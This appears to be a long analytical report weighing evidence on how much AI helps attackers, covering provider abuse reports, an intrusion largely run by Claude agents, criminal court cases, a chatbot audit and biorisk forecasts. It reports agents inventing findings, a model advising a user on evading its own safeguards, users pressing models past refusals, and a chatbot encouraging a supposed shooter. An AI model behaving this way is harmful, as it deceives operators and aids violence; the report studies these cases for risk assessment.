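Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. In an example from Guru and colleagues, an inexperienced user accidentally produces working attack software. Multiplying would give this case a score of zero because the user had no harmful intent, but adding still brings it to an investigator's attention.

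That suits a company deciding which accounts to examine first. It also means an alarming user who achieved nothing can get a high score, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, but say that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

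Better detection could in principle produce the whole rise. Suppose there are always 1,000 low-risk abusers and 500 higher-risk ones, and Anthropic catches and documents a fifth of each group. Its sample contains 200 low-risk accounts and 100 higher-risk ones, so 33% are higher-risk. If it then catches half of the higher-risk group and still a fifth of the low-risk group, the share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed. That would be a big improvement, about 2.5-fold relative to detection of low-risk users. But Anthropic discovered a major espionage campaign at about the time the second half of the study began, and then improved its filters for cyber abuse.

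Better records could have a similar effect, because an investigator who sees more of what an account did has more reasons to give it a high score. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of only about six points in the average would move the share from 33% to 56%.

Users' requests changed much less than their risk ratings. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and use for phishing (tricking people into giving access) fell by 8.6%. Attackers could have become more dangerous by having agents link familiar techniques together, which ATT&CK doesn't record. But some of the rise in risk ratings may reflect what Anthropic could see.

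Models improved a great deal that year, so part of the increase is probably real, but the 1.7-fold rise is a poor estimate of how much more dangerous attackers became. Anthropic could test the alternative explanation by applying its March 2025 detection methods to the whole year's activity and checking whether the share still rises. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample chosen for its detailed records can't establish that.

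### GTG-1002: an intrusion run largely by agents

Anthropic detected that espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

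The human operators chose the targets. Claude agents then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. People approved important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and using stolen passwords, and decided which data to keep. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

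Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. That figure depends heavily on what counts as work. An agent that tries thousands of commands will account for nearly all the activity, even if a person makes the few decisions that matter most. It also isn't clear whether the estimate includes the time people spent designing and building the system that coordinated the agents, though that system mostly combined freely available security tools.

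The agents also frequently overstated their findings and sometimes made them up. For example, they reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check the results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models have completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network without help, so this obstacle has probably shrunk.

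Unlike that practice network, GTG-1002's targets were real organisations with their own defences, so the confirmed break-ins are better evidence that agents can succeed against defended networks. However, most of the roughly 30 targets have no confirmed intrusion, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts failed because a security team noticed. Anthropic discovered the campaign through its own monitoring, which wouldn't have covered the group's activity if it had used a downloaded model.

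There is good reason to be cautious about the details, because the account comes from one company, which names no victims and lists no technical traces that other investigators could look for. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, since the misuse of its product was embarrassing but the report presents Claude as powerful and recommends AI for defence. The central claim, that agents did much of a real intrusion, is plausible given later tests and cases, but the figure of 80% to 90% is much harder to check.

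In the later analysis of 832 accounts, GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because it could link techniques together with little human input.

### The cases from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar methods among criminals and political activists as well as state-backed groups. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and breached at least 14 of them. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

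Anthropic's cases range from conversations about code to agents that attacked several victims for hours or days with little supervision. In all of them, people made the decisions they cared about most, such as choosing victims and working out how to profit. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so an operation's autonomy is a poor predictor of the damage it does.

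The evidence is easier to check than it was for GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical traces for several cases, and in July Microsoft had already described part of one, a Russian espionage operation.

Google's reports describe the same trend in increasingly strong terms. In February 2026, Google wrote that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. The November edition reports that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous systems made up of several agents.

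These phrases don't measure how common the practice is. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI and to have benefited. His remark doesn't measure how common the practice is either, and it isn't a finding about how much AI helped, though it may be a sensible assumption for someone defending a network.

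Google has a broader view than a company that sees only its own model's users. According to CyberInsider, Google's tracker for the third quarter of 2026 also drew on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which victims call in after a break-in. Those investigations can uncover attackers who used other companies' models or downloaded ones, if the attackers left signs of AI use. In one case, a criminal used a group of agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. That is fast, but measuring uplift would require an estimate of how long the same criminal would have taken without the agents.

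OpenAI's published judgement has been more restrained. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published the month before Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's two most recent reports, from June and October 2026, cover covert influence campaigns rather than computer intrusions, so they don't show whether that judgement still holds for hacking.

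The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic also says that the attacks in its September report relied on familiar methods, and argues that AI has mainly changed how much labour such attacks need. Most of this is what Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues call throughput uplift, although for a lone activist it may amount to a new ability.

### Does the attacker's own skill still matter?

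Anthropic claimed in its September report that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, concluded almost the opposite in a report written after July 2026. It found that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI.

Talos used logs and related files that attackers had carelessly left exposed, not a provider's records. Coding assistants keep these logs on the computers where people use them. From the files, Talos could examine how attackers used several companies' models, and often the resulting software too. The sample leaves out attackers who protected or deleted their files.

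One user asked a model to build a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic. The user knew what the tool should do but seemed to understand little about programming or how the tool worked. The model produced a basic version before it began to object, and the user then had to keep persuading it to help with each problem. The user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could be used in an attack, but Talos doesn't report a successful attack.

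This case shows that someone can obtain a working malicious tool without learning how to make one. However, a user who can't repair the tool still depends on the model.

Another person used AI to build a system for sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. Talos judged this user to be experienced with email but at most an intermediate programmer. The model did most of the programming, introduced many faults, and then spent much of its time trying to fix some of them. Because the user knew about email, they could easily spot implausible delivery figures that a complete beginner might have believed.

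Anthropic bases its view partly on how many techniques people used. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The small gap suggests that AI lets beginners attempt nearly as wide a range of tasks as experts, but it doesn't show that their attempts work nearly as well. Guru and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between skill and the rest of the risk score, but that score measures how concerning an account is, not what its user achieved.

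Anthropic's individual cases don't settle the matter either. Its report describes a Chinese-speaking group that used agents to search for unknown security flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Two members were undergraduates, but they had some relevant background. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

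Talos has the better evidence on this point because it looked at the quality of what people built. Its finding also fits RAND's cyber trial, in which novices made their clearest gains on the easiest attack. But the finding may not hold for long, because none of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest models, and a more capable agent will need less help from a user who can recognise and fix its mistakes.

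### Learned, automated or bought

Most of the detailed cases involve automated skill, usually combined with something the attacker already had.

| Case | Main source of added skill | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Talos's traffic-tool user | Automated programming | A goal and, apparently, control of many devices |
| Talos's bulk-email operator | Automated programming | Knowledge of email and the ability to spot some errors |
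| GTG-1002 | Automated intrusion work | Targets, approvals and the system coordinating the agents |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Automated software engineering | Hardware and existing expertise |
| Russian influence campaign in Latin America | Purchased research and automated content | Direction, money and a false identity |
| Customers of criminal chatbots | Purchased access to automated skill | Payment and a task |

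The weapons developers, whom Anthropic also describes in its September report, used Claude in place of human software engineers. They test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Better software might not have been enough to make the rocket work, because software was only part of what they needed.

The influence campaign is the clearest case of attackers paying for skill. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign's operators set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. OpenAI believes the recruits did honest research without knowing they were working for a Russian operation. Much of what the centre published was apparently their own work rather than AI-generated text. The operators evidently found it worthwhile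 to use people who could do original research, even though they had a capable model available.

Buyers of criminal chatbots don't always get what the seller advertises. Google found that one such service, Xanthorox, was advertised as having its own model but relied on commercial ones, as did some of the products that Lin and colleagues examined. Anthropic found a group that sold access to "Claude" but secretly gave customers a different model and stole their real account details.

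None of these cases clearly shows an attacker developing a lasting skill with AI's help, but that doesn't mean it rarely happens. An agent attacking a network is easier to recognise as abuse than someone asking a chatbot to explain networks, who looks much like a student. Logs also show what the model did more clearly than what the user remembered afterwards. Violent offenders' chats, which appear in some criminal cases, may reveal more about the person.

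Attackers can also keep using software they built with a model after losing access to the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance. The Yemeni group likewise kept simulation software that it could use without Claude.

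### The attackers nobody sees

The largest known gap in providers' reports is users of open-weight models, because no provider monitors a model that runs on a private computer. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that one Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models. The two campaigns in that report used ChatGPT anyway, which is how OpenAI found them. OpenAI would have no record of similar campaigns that followed the strategy.

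Because of this gap, an AI company could mistake the loss of dangerous users for the success of its safeguards. If open-weight models improve and serious attackers switch to them, the company will ban fewer serious attackers even if total attacks rise.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also says that some attackers use different models at different stages of an operation, so a single company may see only part of it. Talos watched one attacker switch to a model without safeguards after another model refused to help. The company running the first model would see a refusal in its records, although the attacker went on to complete the task.

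The biology cases are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's September report includes five in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Some of that research could also help people prepare for natural outbreaks, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The cases show that researchers want AI help with potentially dangerous work, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used AI to carry out a biological attack.

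### Would the attack have failed without AI?

In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks for changes in speed, scale and depth. Trials use a similar definition, but an abuse report has no comparison group. Anthropic can observe what an attacker did with Claude, but has to estimate what the attacker would have done without it.

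How much the attackers needed AI probably differs between cases. A well-funded state group like GTG-1002 could have hired more hackers, so AI may mainly have reduced its costs or let it attack more targets at once. The lone activist had fewer alternatives, so it is more likely that some of those 14 break-ins depended on AI. Without AI, the user with the traffic tool might have rented a similar service from other criminals.

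ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so investigators could use its past attacks as a rough baseline and compare the number and speed of its break-ins before and after it adopted AI agents. Changes in its membership or its victims' defences would complicate the comparison, but it would still be more informative than a description of the AI-assisted attacks alone.

Bans could also help show how much a model contributed to an operation. If the operation stops when it loses access to the model, the model was probably important to it. If it continues at the same pace with another model, the first model added little, although AI as a whole may have added a great deal. A provider usually can't see what happens after a ban, so it would need to share cases with other AI companies and with firms that investigate break-ins.

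## Criminal cases and court records

When an AI company bans a cybercriminal's account, it rarely learns what the user does next. Police and courts, by contrast, know what the attacker did, and they can sometimes obtain the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. These records provide detailed evidence about one person, but nobody can rerun the attack without the chatbot to see what difference it made.

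### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in federal court in California.

An amended complaint from the husband of an educational assistant who died in the Tumbler Ridge shooting contains one of the fullest sets of allegations. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed firearms and mass-casualty planning with the shooter, wrote violent stories and gave advice on avoiding its own safeguards, and that the conversations continued until the day of the attack. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports a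 further allegation that ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a firearm part.

These are claims by people seeking damages, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. They rest partly on chat logs, most of which are now public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the logs sealed. At the plaintiffs' request, she withheld limited passages, including "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons.

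Withholding the technical passages was sensible, but it leaves readers with the violent stories and without the evidence that matters most for judging uplift. The judge had to decide only what to seal, not whether the advice was correct, whether the shooter followed it or whether a search engine would have provided the same advice.

The alleged discussion of an attack counts as help with planning. The alleged help with the printed part seems closer to skill, because The Canadian Press, citing the magazine Mother Jones, reports that ChatGPT advised on improving something the shooter had already made. General information about firearms is easy to find without AI, but a chatbot is most likely to be more useful than a search engine for troubleshooting a particular object. To show that the advice mattered, the plaintiffs would need evidence that it worked, that the part affected the attack and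 that the shooter couldn't have fixed the part some other way.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, it says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged the shooter more than 500 times to seek professional help. It also says more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff.

The complaint could be right even if all of those figures are accurate. A count of refusals doesn't show what the model eventually provided. *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Dupré, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal review that found the shooter often got an answer after an initial refusal. The missing references to the school are relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the target, but they are little evidence of whether the conversations taught the shooter anything.

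The timing of the conversations is more helpful to OpenAI. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the shooter complained about a newer version of ChatGPT in late 2025 and spoke of switching to other AI tools. OpenAI says the shooter's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If the shooter switched, another company may hold some of the relevant evidence. If not, the shooter had much less help from a chatbot in the last months before the attack, which makes it less likely that the attack depended on one, although any useful help could have come earlier.

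### The account OpenAI closed

OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's first account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI closed it without telling the police. OpenAI later said in a letter to the Canadian government that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

The plaintiffs dispute this account. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. Courthouse News reports a claim that about a dozen employees saw signs of an imminent risk. OpenAI denies that concern for its reputation or valuation influenced the decision. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

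OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. The company has also changed its referral rules, and said in a letter quoted by The Logic that it would report the same account if it discovered it today. In court, however, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, and that its position differs from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person.

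Much of this dispute is about whether a warning would have prevented the attack, not whether ChatGPT made the attack easier. A bookseller who overhears a customer planning a murder has good reason to call the police, even if the book the customer bought is useless for it. OpenAI's apology and its new rules are therefore not evidence of uplift.

It is also unclear whether a warning from OpenAI would have given police enough reason to act or added little to what they knew. Dupré reports that officers had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken the family's guns.

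The court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. When deciding such a motion, US courts generally assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the court denies the motion, the case will continue, but the ruling won't confirm the plaintiffs' factual claims.

### Three cases from 2025

In January 2025 a US Army special forces soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing the attack. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet and warnings against illegal activity. Given his military background, he was hardly a novice in the sense used in most experimental trials.

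A bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people that May. Federal prosecutors later charged another man with helping to supply the bomber with chemicals. Their complaint cites records from an AI chat application that the bomber had used to research explosives. It also alleges that the two men carried out experiments together, which would have given the bomber practice and a human collaborator. The accused man died in custody before trial, so the allegations were never tested in court.

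The third case is an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI because the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. A victim's widow claims that ChatGPT helped plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned.

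| Case | Evidence of chatbot use | Kind of help | Available elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Police account | Planning and technical facts | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Palm Springs | Federal criminal complaint | Technical information | Probably, and the bomber allegedly had a collaborator |
| Florida State University | Civil claims and a state investigation | Planning, allegedly | Unclear |
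| Tumbler Ridge | Chat logs and civil complaints | Planning and, allegedly, troubleshooting | General information yes, troubleshooting less clearly |

None of these cases shows a chatbot giving someone an ability they clearly couldn't have acquired without it. That isn't surprising, because people carried out shootings and bombings long before chatbots existed. Many such attacks are already likely to succeed without AI, so it has less room to improve the odds than it does with a biological weapon. The cases are therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about how much AI would help with a harder attack.

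### What a chat log leaves out

A complete log can prove that someone asked a question and that the model answered. To show that the answer made the attack possible, an investigator would also have to prove that it was correct, that the attacker relied on it, and that the attacker had no good substitute for it. The last point is usually the hardest to prove, as it is in AI companies' abuse reports.

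A growing number of cases wouldn't prove uplift either. Suppose 40% of adults regularly use chatbots and 50 people commit serious attacks in a year. If chatbots have no effect on violence and attackers use them as often as everyone else, about 20 of the attackers will have a chat history. If use rises to 80%, the number of attackers with a chat history will double to about 40, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

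Investigators could still learn more from individual cases. If an attacker failed at a task for weeks, asked a chatbot about it and succeeded the next day, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot helped than if the attacker had only looked up a fact. Search histories would also be useful, since they might show that the attacker had already found the same information. Even a persuasive case would describe only one person, but a collection of cases recorded in this way could show which kinds of help attackers repeatedly received when they were stuck.

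### Encouragement without new skills

A chatbot could also make an attack more likely by strengthening someone's desire to carry it out or their confidence that they can. Trials don't measure this effect because researchers assign the task to every participant, so a model that gave no uplift in a trial could still lead someone to act.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are partly about this possibility. Judge Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems "a central issue" in the cases. The logs include violent role-play, and Dupré reports that ChatGPT helped imagine online admirers celebrating the shooter. This material may contain no useful technical information, so a filter for weapons instructions could miss it.

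A Connecticut case shows the difference between encouragement and ability more clearly. A man allegedly killed his mother and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson PC, the law firm suing on behalf of the mother's estate, says that the chatbot "validated and amplified his paranoid delusions". The firm has an interest in the outcome. Its claim is about what the man came to believe, and it could be true even if he learned nothing that made killing easier.

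The importance of encouragement depends on how hard the attack is. Suppose 10,000 people are thinking about an attack and one in 1,000 of them tries it:

| | Easy attack (60% of attempts succeed) | Hard attack (1% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot effect | 6 successful attacks | 0.1 |
| Encouragement makes 50% more people try | 9 | 0.15 |
| Technical help adds 10 percentage points to the success rate | 7 | 1.1 |

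With these invented numbers, encouragement does more harm than technical help when the attack is easy, and much less when it is hard. A shooting may need little skill once someone has a weapon, so the main barrier can be the decision to attack. For a biological attack, encouraging more people to try would mostly lead to more failures, unless the chatbot also helped them with the technical work.

Encouragement is even harder to demonstrate than technical help. The Tumbler Ridge logs show the shooter talking about an attack more than a year beforehand, but they can't show whether ChatGPT strengthened that intention, weakened it or merely recorded it. Chatbots may talk some people out of violence, but nobody publishes those conversations because no crime follows, so court cases include only people for whom any dissuasion failed.

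Researchers can't ethically run an experiment that encourages people to be violent, but they could compare the chat histories of attackers with those of people who made similar threats and didn't act. This would require access to very private records. They could also test how models respond to simulated users in distress. The complaints single out GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), and that model had a reputation for flattering its users. Simulated conversations should show whether some models flatter users much more than others, but they wouldn't show how a real person would react.

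### Testers posing as attackers

*Killer Apps*, an audit released in March 2026, tested whether chatbots would answer people who seemed to be planning violence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, worked on it with CNN. Testers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked about school shootings, assassinations and bombings, hinting at their intentions. Desmarais (2026) reports that the team analysed more than 700 responses.

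Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time.

These percentages measure how often chatbots answered, not how much the answers would help an attacker. The audit had no comparison group using a search engine, and nobody tried to carry out a plan. A chatbot that always answered with facts from the first page of search results would score 100%, though it might add almost nothing to an attacker's abilities. One that refused 95% of requests would be rated much safer, even if one of its answers solved a problem that had stopped an attacker for months.

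The test is still useful for evaluating safeguards, because the clues gave the chatbots a reason to refuse even ordinary-looking questions. Real attackers may hide their intentions better, so a high refusal rate in this test doesn't guarantee one in practice.

The audit also recorded whether the chatbots discouraged the testers, which most uplift studies ignore. Claude actively discouraged them in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* recounts that DeepSeek once wished a supposed attacker a happy shooting. Such responses might affect a teenager who hasn't yet decided whether to act, even though they don't change what a person is able to do.

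## Expert forecasts, risk models and developers' thresholds

No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic, so there are no past attacks in which to look for an effect of AI. The trials cover only small, harmless tasks. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from their results, researchers have to judge how many people would try, how often they would fail for reasons the trials leave out, and how much harm a successful attack would do. They have tried to make those judgements explicit enough for others to dispute.

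### Asking experts for a number

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change under various conditions.

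| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections against people tricking AI models into answering, and a legal requirement for DNA manufacturers to check customers and orders. The first safeguard also assumes that frontier models stay proprietary, which already looks doubtful because people can download capable models such as Kimi K3. The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world with tighter controls than today's.

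The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a living virus would be a far bigger change than a high score on a written test, yet it has the lower estimate. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign that AI had advanced in many other ways. Or the medians may be too imprecise for a difference of a quarter of a percentage point to be meaningful.

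Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. SecureBio and the Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the annual risk is now 1.5%. People who expected this result in the 2030s were probably imagining a world with much more powerful AI in general than existed in 2025, when it happened. A later survey supports this reading. Parry and colleagues, also at the Institute, questioned 77 forecasters after o3 had passed the mark, and the forecasters' median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The survey used a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters were different.

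Sixty-five forecasters in the second survey answered again after learning the results of the Active Site laboratory trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters hadn't seen the later reanalysis of the trial's chats, which traced many failures to mistakes that newer models no longer make, so some may have lowered their estimates too far.

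Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and some may just have moved closer to the others' answers.

Ten years without such an epidemic would also do little to show which estimate is right, because the chance of that is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than the specialists did, which is some reason to listen to them, but predicting how students will do in a laboratory is a different task from predicting a catastrophe.

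### Multiplying the parts of a lone attack

A single probability doesn't show where two experts disagree. Righetti tries to solve this for one narrow threat, an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people and is started by a lone attacker or a group of up to five, with no organisation or state directing them. The model multiplies six estimates: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

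Righetti then supposes that AI becomes good at coaching people in both laboratory work and planning. The test for laboratory work is a trial in which AI raises the share of science and technology graduates who can complete the whole process by 10 percentage points. The test for planning is a score of 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale for attack plans, about twice what teams with only the internet achieved in 2023. If AI passed both tests and nobody added safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from this source would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and annual deaths from 2,000 to 14,000.

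Multiplying the central estimates for each type of person shows where the increase comes from:

| Type of person | Annual chance now | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates (150,000) | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science and technology graduates (20 million) | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Others (200 million) | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

The totals differ slightly from the published ones, which come from simulations. (Righetti's tables also label one input as the share of attackers who would be caught, but the results only fit if it is the share who wouldn't be.)

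About three-quarters of the modelled risk currently comes from people who already have the skill, so if AI made the two less skilled groups five times as able and changed nothing else, the total would only double. Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a similar answer when they imagined a repeat trial with a fivefold uplift, raising their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%. The agreement may be partly luck, since their question also covered laboratory accidents and larger groups.

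Nearly half of the increase in the table comes from Righetti's assumption that the share of graduates and others who try would double once they knew that AI improved their chances. Without that assumption, the total with AI coaching would be about 0.7%. The assumption is plausible, and Batalis and Sandbrink raised the same worry, but no trial has measured the effect, so it is still a guess. Righetti's calculations show how much willingness to try matters. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million alone leaves them below 33,000. Doing both takes them above 100,000.

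Censuses and past pandemics give a fair idea of two inputs, how many graduates there are and how many people an epidemic might kill. The evidence is much weaker on how many people would attempt an attack and whether their virus would spread. Righetti puts the chance of spread at 20%, relying heavily on private conversations with experts, and leaves out the details because they could help an attacker. That is the right choice, but it means outsiders can't check one of the most important numbers.

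The results are correspondingly uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and 0.15% to 13% with AI coaching. The low end of the AI-coaching range equals the baseline's central estimate. The death figures are medians of the simulations. A few simulated epidemics are enormous, which pulls the average above the median, and the average is the better figure for weighing the cost of safeguards.

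Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% for the baseline and 0.6% with AI coaching, close to Righetti's. They had read a draft with Righetti's figures before giving their own, so the agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Even after reading it, some gave ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

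### Cyberattacks, where there are incidents to count

Computer crime has an advantage for modellers because criminals attack networks every day and victims record their losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses incident data, case studies and expert review to build baselines for nine kinds of attack. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

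Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The model predicts annual losses of $20 million. If victims reported $100 million, at least one input must be wrong. Nobody can check the model of lone-actor epidemics in a similar way.

Past incidents can inform only the baseline estimates. To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues had to ask nine cybersecurity experts how each of the four factors would change with a model's score on two hacking benchmarks. The experts gave estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder.

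For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but usually predicted less uplift in quantities, and they were less uncertain. Their confidence isn't reassuring, because they may share the same blind spots and they diverged most from the humans on difficult tasks, where good estimates matter most.

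With the AI of 2025, the risk models showed some uplift in seven of the nine cases. They showed more if AI could do every task in the benchmarks, which is probably the more relevant result by now. AI didn't consistently favour weak or strong attackers, and all four factors contributed to the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish them to help experts pinpoint where they disagree, which even wrong numbers can do.

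### From evidence to thresholds

AI companies rarely base their decisions on estimates of total risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a threshold based on the probability or severity of harm would measure risk most directly but is hard to apply reliably. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to apply but is a poor indicator of danger. Most companies base their thresholds on what the model can do, as a compromise between the two.

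In May 2025, six of the Forum's members used versions of the same threshold for biology. They asked whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum admits that "significantly" has no agreed definition, so each developer has to judge for itself.

Small differences in wording can also change which models cross a threshold. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Anthropic's required only that the model significantly assist someone with a basic science background, who was assumed to have funding and up to a year. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% might meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of Amazon's.

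The Forum sensibly recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. But without rules for combining the evidence, a company can give most weight to whichever test suits it.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, according to that model's system card. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had still not reached CB-2.

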